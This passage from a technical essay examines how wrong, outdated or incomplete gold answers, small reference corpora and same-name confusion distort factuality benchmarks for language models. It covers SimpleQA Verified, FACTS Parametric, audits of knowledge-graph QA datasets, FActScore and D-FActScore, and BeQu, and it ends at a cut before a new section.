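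o4-mini's gain is more difficult to explain. It attempted 96.5% of the questions, so it could have benefited from the ranges, but the new mix of topics and answer types could also have suited it. Haas and colleagues give step-by-step scores only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scoring every model on the same 1,073 questions before and after the ranges would show how much the labels mattered for each.

### The gap between the top two models

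Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 on both versions of the benchmark, by 3.3 points on SimpleQA Verified. The conflict and range steps together raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, more than this lead, but they presumably raised GPT-5's score too. To reverse the order, they would have had to raise GPT-5's score by over three points more than Gemini's. Over the whole revision, GPT-5 gained only 1.3 points more than Gemini.

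The smaller number of questions is a greater problem for this comparison. If the two models' errors were independent, the 3.3-point lead would be about 1.5 standard errors, which happens fairly often by chance. The original 4.6-point lead, on 4,326 questions, would be more than four. Both figures are rough because the models answered the same questions and their errors probably overlap. But despite its faults, the original SimpleQA gave stronger evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead.

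The order of the next two models depends on the metric. GPT-5 beats o3 on F1, 52.3 to 51.9, but o3 has the higher accuracy, 51.6% to 50.9%, because it declined fewer questions.

### FACTS Parametric

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced FACTS Parametric, another Google benchmark of short factual questions. Its 2,104 questions reflect what many users want to know, and some look like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Half are private, to keep developers from fitting their models to them.

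The construction reverses part of OpenAI's process. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, first drafted an answer to each question, and Cheng and colleagues kept the questions whose answers Wikipedia supported. They gave these to five models with downloadable weights, without search, and kept only those that all five got wrong. At this stage, an answer counted as wrong if it differed from Gemini's draft, so a question with a false draft would usually have passed the filter. Three people then checked each remaining answer against the web and could correct it or reject the question.

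These checkers could see the draft answer, while OpenAI's second trainer had to find an answer independently. It is easier to overlook a mistake in a plausible answer than to make the same mistake from scratch. But the checkers had to reject an answer if reliable sources contradicted it, and a question could stay only if they found a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the responses. Cheng and colleagues added a fourth label, "unknown", for cases in which the grader can't tell whether the response matches the gold answer, and they average three grades for each response. Here are the results for five models:

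| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when attempted | Declined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 77.6% | 1.4% | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 64.5% | 1.9% | 63.8 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% | 24.2 |

Google's models may do well because one of them drafted the answers and grades the responses. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of the grader by having a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 grade the responses, and the ranking stayed the same. This doesn't show whether the drafted answers give Google's models an advantage. SimpleQA Verified offers a partial comparison, because OpenAI's trainers wrote its original answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 lead over GPT-5 is 3.3 points on SimpleQA Verified and 4.1 points on this benchmark, so any advantage over GPT-5 from the drafted answers is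 probably small.

o3 and GPT-5 again change places depending on the metric. FACTS Parametric ranks models by accuracy, which puts o3 first, and SimpleQA Verified ranks them by F1, which puts GPT-5 first. The two leaderboards appear to disagree about these models, but their underlying results are much the same.

### Newer scores and a new instruction

The same month, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 17.6-point gain is four times as large as the combined effect of the conflict and range steps, so the labels can't account for it. Haas and colleagues had measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at 55.3%, so repeated tests of the same model can differ by nearly a percentage point. Gemini 3 Pro's score is a year old and may not be the current record.

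Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own tests of language models, reports accuracy on SimpleQA Verified instead of F1. Since August 27, 2026, it has also ended each question with an instruction to treat the task as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The instruction reduced the average rate from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired its earlier scores.

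This change can affect scores more than any correction to the gold answers. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 guesses right on only one in ten of the questions it used to decline, its accuracy rises by 6.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro can gain at most two points from such questions. The change also affects Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists SimpleQA Verified among the 59 benchmarks behind the index.

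The instruction allows a fairer comparison of how much models know, because a cautious model no longer loses credit for facts it knows but isn't sure of. But it also removes any reward for recognizing uncertainty, which OpenAI designed SimpleQA to measure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Training a model to do well under Epoch AI's rules would add to that problem, although the rules are reasonable for measuring what a finished model knows.

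## Wrong and outdated gold answers

For SimpleQA, two people independently looked up the answer to every question. Many other benchmarks copy their gold answers from a knowledge graph, a database such as Freebase or Wikidata that stores facts as links between things, for example between a film and its director. Copying takes little work, but the database's errors and gaps carry over to the benchmark, and the answers stay as they were on the day they were copied.

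### An audit of 16 knowledge-graph benchmarks

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 of these benchmarks by hand in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. They focused mostly on WebQSP and CWQ because about 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 had used one or both to test systems that combine a language model with a knowledge graph. WebQSP's questions come from Google's search suggestions, and paid workers answered them using Freebase. Software turned WebQSP's questions into the more complex ones in CWQ, which workers then reworded.

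The team drew 100 questions at random from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of the others, or 1,180 in all (two versions of one benchmark shared a sample). Two annotators reviewed each question independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged whether the gold answer was correct, whether the question was clear and, where the benchmark stored a database query, whether the query fitted the question. These are the results for seven of the benchmarks:

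| Benchmark | Year | Source of the answers | Questions checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | 2018 | a film database | 60 | 20.0% |
| GrailQA | 2020 | Freebase | 60 | 30.0% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | 2025 | YAGO | 60 | 45.0% |
| CWQ | 2018 | Freebase | 300 | 49.3% |
| WebQSP | 2016 | Freebase | 100 | 52.0% |
| CFQ | 2020 | Freebase | 60 | 71.7% |
| FreeBaseQA | 2019 | Freebase | 60 | 98.7% |

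Sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way for WebQSP, 6 for CWQ and up to 13 for the smaller samples. The age of the datasets can't explain all the low rates, since Dynamic-KGQA was new when the team checked it. FreeBaseQA has by far the cleanest answers, but its questions are easy. GPT-4o got 90% of them right by exact match without looking anything up.

The team found several kinds of fault:

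| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?" (WebQSP) | The gold answer is 1984, the year of his debut. He returned in 1995. |
| Outdated answer | "Who is the president of Peru now?" (WebQSP) | The gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. |
| Incomplete answer | Which heraldic supporters are on the British coat of arms? (GraphQuestions) | The gold answer is the lion, without the unicorn. |
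| Ambiguous question | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" (WebQSP) | Several athletes and fictional characters have this name. |
| No factual answer | "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" (WebQSP) | The answer is a matter of taste. |

CWQ has the same kinds of faults, and others caused by its automatic construction. One question asks for the time zone of the place whose time zone is Central Western, and the gold answers are three forms of government.

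Every model that knows the fact loses a point when the gold answer is wrong, but when the gold answer is incomplete, only a model that names the missing item does. The published rates don't separate these cases, so WebQSP's 52% can't be read as the score a perfect model would get. The team was also strict about outdated answers. In one MetaQA example, it called a list of release dates incomplete because the list lacked a film from 2023, five years after the benchmark appeared.

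The audit doesn't show how much the faults changed any result, because Zhang and colleagues did not correct WebQSP and CWQ and score models on them again. Instead, they built a new benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote its questions from Wikidata, each with a database query, and software kept a question only if the query returned the stored answer. In the same kind of manual check, 289 of 300 answers were correct. The team scored 14 systems on this benchmark both by exact match and with a prompted grader. GPT-4.1 scored 47.4% by exact match and 57.0% with the grader, and only the two weakest systems changed places. Because only the grading method changed, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of bad gold answers.

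The faults in WebQSP and CWQ probably affect rankings, because they favour systems that look up answers in Freebase, the database the gold answers came from. Freebase closed in 2016, so a system that looks up the president of Peru there may well find Humala and get credit, while a language model that names the current president from memory is marked wrong. Many of the systems tested on these two benchmarks use Freebase.

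### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

A benchmark can tolerate more label errors if they affect all models alike. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this when using factual questions to estimate models' undisclosed parameter counts. The idea is that a model can't work out the founding year of a small museum by reasoning, so it has to store the year, which takes parameters.

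The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each. Li tested 93 models whose sizes are public and fitted a line,

A = α log₁₀ N + β,

where A is accuracy and N is the number of parameters in billions. Accuracy rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its accuracy and solves for N. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. On this scale, a single point of accuracy changes the estimate by about 16%, so even a few bad questions could matter.

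Li used two sets of filters, the first while building the benchmark. Six reference models of increasing size answered each candidate question, and Li placed the question in a tier according to the smallest model that got it right. If a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong, Li took this as a sign of ambiguity and dropped the question. This removed about 15% of the candidates. It must also have removed some questions that a smaller model really could answer and a larger one couldn't, so the fit between size and accuracy is probably closer than it would be on unselected questions.

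The second set of filters looked for shared names in the finished benchmark. The 345 questions about computer scientists ask for a person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Software searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for each person's name and flagged the question if a different researcher with exactly the same name worked at another institution and had at least 100 citations. It flagged any of the 557 Wikidata questions if another item of the same type had the same label and the question gave no detail to tell them apart. The filters flagged 59 researcher questions (17%) and 29 Wikidata questions (5%). Li removed these and one question with a known wrong answer, which left 1,311 of the 1,400.

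Removing the 89 questions changed little. R², the share of the variation in accuracy that size explains, rose from 0.900 to 0.910. The 90% interval narrowed from a factor of 3.45 in either direction to 3.20. The size estimates for leading closed models moved by less than 5%, equivalent to about a third of a point of accuracy relative to the line. The accuracies may have changed more, because Li fitted a new line to the cleaned questions, and an equal change in every model's accuracy would shift the line by the same amount and leave the size estimates unchanged.

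The treatment of wrong answers had a much larger effect than the filters. An earlier version of the benchmark subtracted points for wrong answers. Li dropped this penalty after two outside readers pointed out that the estimates for leading models were sensitive to it. In the revised paper, changing the penalty changes the estimates by a factor of two or three, depending on the company, although the line fits about equally well each time. Companies train their models to decline questions at very different rates, so a penalty affects some models more than others.

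Li also uses the two next-to-hardest tiers to guess which models are related, by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer. Bad gold answers do more harm here, because two unrelated models that both give the true answer will seem to share a hallucination. There can't be many such questions left, because models from different companies typically share none of their wrong answers. But some comparisons use about ten questions that both models missed, so a single bad gold answer is enough to reach the 10% at which Li considers two models related.

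### How reliable Wikidata is for obscure facts

Li separately audited the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers. The paper gives their number as 557, but its table lists only 341 Wikidata questions in those tiers and 557 across all seven tiers. Either the audit covered more tiers than described or the number is wrong.

Some Wikidata entries were false. Wikidata listed 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, where Wikipedia has 2017, and listed a bronze foundry as the creator of Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*. Other entries were right, but the question was ambiguous. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. A third group of questions had politically disputed answers, such as which country Cape Plaka in Crimea belongs to. Checking can't settle these, so a benchmark can only leave them out or accept more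 than one answer.

While looking for replacement questions, Li compared about 120 Wikidata facts with other web sources. The pass rate depended heavily on the kind of fact:

| Fact | Pass rate | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | |
| Founding year | about 95% | |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | |
| Director of a film | 67–100% | |
| Founder | 75% | sometimes an organization instead of a person |
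| Sculptor | about 70% | often the foundry |
| Painter | about 70% | many paintings share a title |
| Screenwriter | 50% | confuses the author of the story with the screenwriter |
| Headquarters | 25% | often out of date |

These rates are rough because they rest on only about a dozen checks per kind of fact. Even if all twelve checks succeed, the true rate could be below 80%. The differences are still too large to be chance alone, and most of them make sense. For example, a company's location changes more often than the mouth of a river. Wikidata still listed the electronics company Roku in Los Gatos years after its move to San Jose. PopQA's gold answers, which also come from Wikidata, may have similar problems.

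Most of Li's 119 changes added wording that identifies the subject, such as a country or region. Li replaced the question in 51 cases, partly to bring in new kinds of facts, since the two hardest tiers had asked only for founding years. Li also corrected four or five gold answers (the paper gives both numbers). These questions had been placed in the hardest tier because some of the reference models' correct answers were marked wrong. After the corrections, they all moved to the fifth tier.

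### When a name or fact is missing from the database

A database can have missing entries as well as false or ambiguous ones. When a model mentions a dish and software finds no dish of that name in Wikidata, the model has hallucinated only if it made the dish up. The dish may instead be real but have no entry, or have an entry that doesn't list the model's spelling as an alias.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) encountered such cases in *MAKIEVAL*, which measures how well models know different cultures. They asked seven models for short texts in 13 languages, for example about a person from Turkey having dinner. GPT-4o-mini picked out the names of dishes, books, songs and so on, and software looked up each name in Wikidata's labels and aliases, first in the language of the prompt, then in English. When the software found a matching item, it followed the item's links upward to check that the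 item was the right kind of thing, since "lemon" is both a fruit and a film. If no chain of links led to a suitable category, the software recorded the name as unresolved.

Zhao and colleagues exclude names that they can't match to a Wikidata item. This is fairer than counting them as hallucinations, but it can still distort a comparison between languages. One of their measures counts the different items a model mentions. If Wikidata has fewer Thai labels than English ones, the measure will miss more of the dishes a model names in Thai, and the second search in English won't help much with a name in Thai script. Zhao and colleagues found that models tend to show more cultural awareness when prompted in English, and some of that difference could come from Wikidata's coverage.

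A fact missing from the gold answers raises the same problem as a missing name. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how people should divide their time when checking facts that language models extracted from documents. In one experiment, models read 500 documents from Re-DocRED and listed the relations they found, such as which region a town is in. The gold answers were 17,284 facts that annotators had marked in the same documents. Precision is the share of a model's extracted facts that match a gold answer.

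An extracted fact can fail to match even though the document states it, because annotators overlook things. To estimate how often this happened, the team gave a sample of each model's unmatched facts to two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They judged that the document supported 20.5% of the supposedly wrong facts from Qwen3.5-27B and 15.8% of those from GPT-4.1. Counting these as correct raises Qwen's precision from 0.421 to 0.54:

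0.421 + 0.205 × (1 − 0.421) = 0.54.

There was a further choice to make. In about 15% of the extracted facts, one of the two things named matched nothing that the annotators had marked. Lin and colleagues left these facts out of the main calculation, but also reported what happens if they are all wrong or all right:

| Treatment | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with an unmatched name left out (main result) | 0.421 | 0.307 |
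| Those facts counted as wrong | 0.360 | 0.259 |
| Those facts counted as right | 0.504 | 0.414 |
| Main result, with likely omissions counted as right | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Main result, with a later revision of the gold answers | 0.426 | 0.311 |

Qwen stays ahead under every treatment, but its precision ranges from 0.36 to 0.54. The highest figure is the least certain, because language models made all the judgements behind it and no person checked them. A third judge model, GPT-6 Astra, gave nearly the same results (0.544 and 0.403), so one judge's errors are unlikely to explain the figure, but all three could share a bias towards accepting plausible claims.

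The last row shows that scores hardly changed with Re²-DocRED, a published revision of the dataset that added 4,719 facts. All the added facts concern pairs of things that already had a relation in the gold answers, and none matched the unlisted facts in the team's check. The result doesn't contradict the judges, because the revision doesn't test whether the annotators overlooked whole pairs, which is mostly what the judges thought had happened.

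The judges also found that the dataset sometimes linked names to the wrong entries in the reference database. In a sample of cases where the system and the gold answer linked the same name to different entries, they found the gold answer wrong about 65% of the time for Qwen's facts and 63% for GPT-4.1's. The judges agreed closely on these cases (kappa around 0.9), but much less on whether the gold answer had the right relation (kappa around 0.4). Many of the disputes about relations were over convention, such as whether a place has a "location" or belongs to an administrative area.

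### Answers that have gone out of date

SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers "India" is now marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common such outdated answers are in five benchmarks: SelfAware, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions with a passage to read) and TruthfulQA (questions that many people answer with a misconception).

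A language model first picked out the questions whose answers can change. In a check of 150 questions, it found all the time-sensitive ones, but about one in six of the questions it picked were not time-sensitive. For each question picked, software looked for a current answer in Wikipedia and, if that failed, ran up to 15 Google searches. After each search, a language model checked whether the evidence was sufficient. Wikipedia was enough for only 22% of the questions. All the searches were run on July 18 and 19, 2025. People who reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers found about 90% of them accurate, so some gold answers that look outdated are probably still right.

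Jiang and colleagues then collected responses from eight models released in 2023 and 2024 and had a language model decide which answers agreed. With g for the gold answer, r for the retrieved answer and m for the model's response, they define three measures over the time-sensitive questions:

drift score = share with g ≠ r

misleading rate = share with m = r and m ≠ g

alignment gap = share with m = r, minus share with m = g

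The drift score is the share of gold answers that are out of date. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong. The alignment gap also counts the opposite case, in which a model gets credit for an outdated answer.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Share of the benchmark | Published drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 251 | 2.2% | 37.1% |
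| BoolQ | 450 | 13.8% | 63.8% |
| Natural Questions | 798 | 10.2% | 24.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 160 | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| SelfAware | 276 | 11.2% | 28.3% |

Two of these drift scores conflict with the paper's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the retrieved answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, and its misleading rate was 17.1%. On the remaining 60.7%, its response matched both the retrieved answer and the gold answer, so the two answers agree, and at most 39.3% of the gold answers can be out of date. On Natural Questions, it matched only the retrieved answer 24.1% of the time and only the gold answer 11.0% of the time. The two answers differ in all of these cases, so at least 35.1% of the gold answers are out of date. A few mistakes in matching answers could not explain gaps this large. Both published drift scores are identical, to two decimal places, to the share of current answers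 that another model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave on the same benchmark, so someone probably copied them from the wrong row.

The drift scores also cover only the time-sensitive questions. A peer reviewer of the paper multiplied each benchmark's drift score by its share of time-sensitive questions and found that between 0.8% (TriviaQA) and 8.8% (BoolQ) of each whole benchmark was out of date. With the limits above, BoolQ's share falls to 5.4% or less, and the share for Natural Questions rises from 2.5% to at least 3.6%. Jiang and colleagues replied that such totals understate the problem, because models regularly lose credit for correct answers to the affected questions. The reviewer's figure is more useful for interpreting a benchmark's overall score, and the drift score is more useful for judging how well a model keeps up with events.

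For comparing models, the most useful figure is the change in the overall score if the retrieved answers replaced the gold ones. It equals the alignment gap multiplied by the share of time-sensitive questions. This gives the following changes, in points, for two models released in the same month:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| BoolQ | +0.6 | −1.7 |
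| Natural Questions | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | +3.1 | −0.5 |
| SelfAware | +1.7 | +0.7 |

GPT-4o-mini's score rises relative to Llama 3.1 8B's on every benchmark, by up to 3.5 points. A change of that size would be enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, even though most questions are unaffected.

Jiang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that newer models lose more credit because of outdated gold answers. GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate averages about 21% over the five benchmarks, but Llama 3.1 8B's averages 11%, slightly lower than that of Llama 2 7B, which came out a year earlier. A model loses credit this way only if it gives the current answer, so what a model has learned seems to matter more than when it was released. Today's leading models have learned far more, and from later text, so they probably lose more credit on these benchmarks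 than any of the eight models tested.

BoolQ is a reading test that normally supplies a passage with each question. When GPT-4o-mini saw the passage, its alignment gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 points, which means that it agreed with the old gold answers much more often than with the current ones. The paper describes this as outdated text misleading the model. That description fits if "correct" means true today, but if it means supported by the passage, the gold answers are not outdated and a model that answers from the passage is doing the task as intended.

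Benchmark builders can avoid outdated answers by asking only about facts that don't change, as OpenAI tried to do for SimpleQA, or by putting a date in the question. They can also update the answers. Retrieving current answers for the 798 Natural Questions items cost an estimated $50. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues generated from Wikidata, every question comes with a database query, so anyone can rerun the queries to refresh the answers. The refreshed answers will match Wikidata, but Wikidata itself may be outdated and, for example, still list a headquarters that a company left years ago.

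## Open-ended text: people who share a name and claims without evidence

A model's biography of a person may contain thirty facts, and benchmark builders can't store gold answers in advance because they don't know which facts the model will include. Instead, they have a grader check the response against a reference corpus, a collection of documents. They must decide which documents are about the right person and how to count a claim that the documents never mention.

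### Splitting a biography into claims

The best-known method of this kind dates from 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model cut each response into atomic claims, and people corrected the cuts. Hired fact-checkers then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The team chose such small units because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A response's score is

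FActScore = supported claims / all claims,

and a system's score is the average over the responses in which it didn't decline. A model can therefore raise its score by declining difficult names or by writing less, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims as well.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
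| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

These shares include irrelevant claims in the total, so those claims count against the system. Without them, PerplexityAI would score about 85% and ChatGPT about 65%. Some of the irrelevant claims were about someone else, as when a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. Others built on an earlier unsupported claim.

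The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version that uses open models, keeps all three assumptions. They hold fairly well for biographies. Two fact-checkers agreed on the label for 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. But Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. Its page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave the year he became ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table.

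"Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. In a sample of 30 such claims from PerplexityAI, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. Another seven were mostly claims that a page should have mentioned if they were true, such as a role in *Cleopatra* for the actress Julia Faye, which neither her page nor the film's mentions. Inferring that a claim is false because Wikipedia omits it is reasonable for a well-documented person but less so for an obscure one. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found that three were true. If a tenth of all its unsupported claims were true, ChatGPT's score would rise by about three points, although a sample this small is consistent with a true share anywhere from 2% to 27%.

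The team also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. For each system, the best variant came within two points of the human score. But the variant that was best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was 10 points off for PerplexityAI, an error the team could detect only by comparing its scores with the human labels.

### When every claim is true of somebody

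A swimmer and an American football coach were both named Dick Hanley. Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of "Dick Hanley" that gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the coach's year of death, 1970. Each claim in the text was true of one of the two men, so the text had a FActScore of 100%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died at about 34.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, use this example to show that a text can be false even if each claim in it is supported on its own. FActScore's written definition allows this because any part of the source can support a claim. A grader restricted to one man's page would catch the error, but someone would first have to choose the page, and the prompt contained only a name.

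Their corrected metric, D-FActScore, makes that choice as follows:

1. Cut the text into atomic claims, as before.
2. Group the claims by the person they seem to describe. Two claims belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they are about the same person.
3. For each group, find the person whose Wikipedia page supports the largest share of its claims.
4. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

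If sᵢ is the number of supported claims in group i, and N is the number of claims in the whole text, then

D-FActScore = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / N.

Suppose a text in the style of the Hanley biography makes four claims about what seems to be one man:

| Claim | Swimmer's page | Coach's page |
|---|---|---|
| He was a swimmer | supports | doesn't support |
| He was born in 1936 | supports | doesn't support |
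| He was American | supports | supports |
| He died in 1970 | doesn't support | supports |

The text's FActScore is 4/4 because at least one page supports each claim. D-FActScore treats all four claims as one group. The swimmer's page supports three of them and the coach's page supports two, so the grader picks the swimmer and the text scores 3/4. If the text had said that another Dick Hanley, a football coach, died in 1970, the claims would form two groups, each supported by its own page, and the score would correctly be 100%.

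The metric is lenient toward a text that mixes two people, because it scores the text against whichever person fits best. A half-and-half mix still scores about 50%, although it describes no real person.

To test models on such names, Chiang and Lee drew 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles with the same title. Each name had 4.6 entries on average. They gave each model five retrieved passages, often about several people with the same name, and asked for a biography. Three fact-checkers labelled 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. An automatic version of the metric scored five models on all 500 names.

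| | FActScore, people | D-FActScore, people | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | | | 94.8 | 86.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 94.6 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 94.2 | 88.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | | | 90.0 | 87.7 |

In the human labels, Llama 2 13B leads Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but trails it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copies sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate, while Tulu copies less and better separates people who share a name. The evidence for the exact size of the reversal is thin, because it comes from 100 texts per model and annotators agreed on only 74% of the claims in the few Llama texts that two people labelled. In the automatic run, the two models are almost level on FActScore, and Tulu is again ahead on D-FActScore.

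Vicuna's rank changes more, from last of the five models on FActScore to third on D-FActScore, where it is ahead of a Llama model ten times its size. It also rose from last to third when Chiang and Lee repeated the run with different worked examples in the prompt.

Merging people may not explain the whole drop between the two metrics. D-FActScore also narrows the evidence to a single page, so a true claim that appears only on another page, such as a team's, counts as unsupported. ChatGPT hardly merged anyone, since a reader would count 2.2 people in its average text and the facts came from 2.3, but its human-labelled score still fell by 6.2 points. If the narrower evidence lowered every model's score by that much, merging would account for about 10 of the 16 points that Llama 2 13B lost. The automatic version of D-FActScore, however, misses part of the problem, since its scores on the same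 300 texts were 4 to 8 points higher than the human ones.

These models are old, but current ones still confuse names. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on slightly altered names of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the altered name to mean the real figure in 66% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95%. This helps if the user has mistyped the name, but if the name belongs to somebody less famous, the model writes a biography of the wrong person.

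### BeQu and the size of the reference corpus

A benchmark can avoid most of the same-name problem by leaving out ambiguous names, as Li did for questions about researchers. BeQu, a 2026 benchmark, used a language model to rate how ambiguous each name was and dropped the most ambiguous ones. This doesn't settle how to score claims without evidence, and BeQu's published labels are detailed enough to show how much the results depend on that choice.

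Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, built BeQu around 10,000 Wikipedia subjects. They don't ask questions. They tell the model to list every fact it knows about a subject as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. For each subject they collected a reference corpus, consisting of the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and had a language model extract the facts in it. A second language model, Gemma 4 26B, then grades in both directions:

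- *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that the corpus supports. The grader sees the ten most relevant passages and labels each statement entailed, contradicted or neutral. Neutral means that the passages don't settle the matter or that they conflict.
- *Recall* is the share of the facts extracted from the corpus that follow from the model's list.

The ranking uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall. GPT-5.4 came first among 20 models, with 67.1% precision and 26.4% recall.

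Gemma agreed with people on 83% of 200 statements, half from each direction. That is respectable for three labels, but it doesn't show which way Gemma errs. If Gemma labels too many supported statements neutral, every precision score is too low. Some of its neutral labels look too strict. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, and Gemma labelled this neutral because the passages placed the college in Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat.

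The corpus itself is the larger problem. On 100 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski fetched more documents and counted how many new facts appeared. The 20 documents held on average 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of the information in 200. Let t be the share of a model's statements that are true and h the share of those true statements that the corpus documents. A grader that makes no mistakes will then measure a precision of

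h × t.

If t is 90% and h is 70%, measured precision is 63%, and 27 of every 37 statements counted against the model are true. The 55% figure shows that h must be well below 100% for a model that goes into detail, but it is not an estimate of h, because models mostly state well-known facts, which the first documents are likely to include.

A small corpus has the opposite effect on recall. If a corpus of 200 documents holds about 2.4 times as many facts, and GPT-5.4's list covered none of the additional ones, its recall would fall from 26% to about 11%. The real figure would be between the two.

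Giordano and Razniewski reply that the ranking is robust because they check every model against the same corpus. This would follow if every model had the same h. But if one model lists five basic facts about a village, nearly all of them will be in any corpus, while a model that lists forty will include some found only in a local history. Checking both models against the same corpus therefore lowers the second model's score more.

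### Leaving the neutral statements out

Across all 20 models, Gemma labelled 49.2% of statements entailed, 43.8% neutral and only 7.0% contradicted. BeQu's precision counts the neutral ones as failures. Leaving them out means dividing the entailed share by the sum of the entailed and contradicted shares, which raises precision over all models from 49% to 88%. These are the results for six of them:

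| | Entailed (published precision) | Neutral | Contradicted | Precision without neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 26.3% | 2.8% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 28.2% | 4.7% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 37.3% | 18.2% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 56.7% | 4.1% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.7% | 70.3% | 8.0% | 73% |

Leaving out neutral statements reverses the order of Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3 Flash. Scout leads by 5 points on published precision but trails by 20 without the neutrals, because the corpus contradicted its statements more than four times as often as Gemini's. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 45 statements per subject, more than twice as many as GPT-5.4, so it probably included more details that 20 documents don't cover. On this evidence, its lower published precision doesn't mean that it makes more things up than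 Scout.

Leaving out neutral statements can also make a model look much more accurate than it is. Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". The right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 wrote 213 statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 617 about 91. No document describes the Valdora Strait, so a grader would find little evidence to contradict a statement about its depth. A precision score that ignored neutral statements would therefore exclude nearly all of these inventions, which are the clearest hallucinations in the study.

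### The same claims checked against different sources

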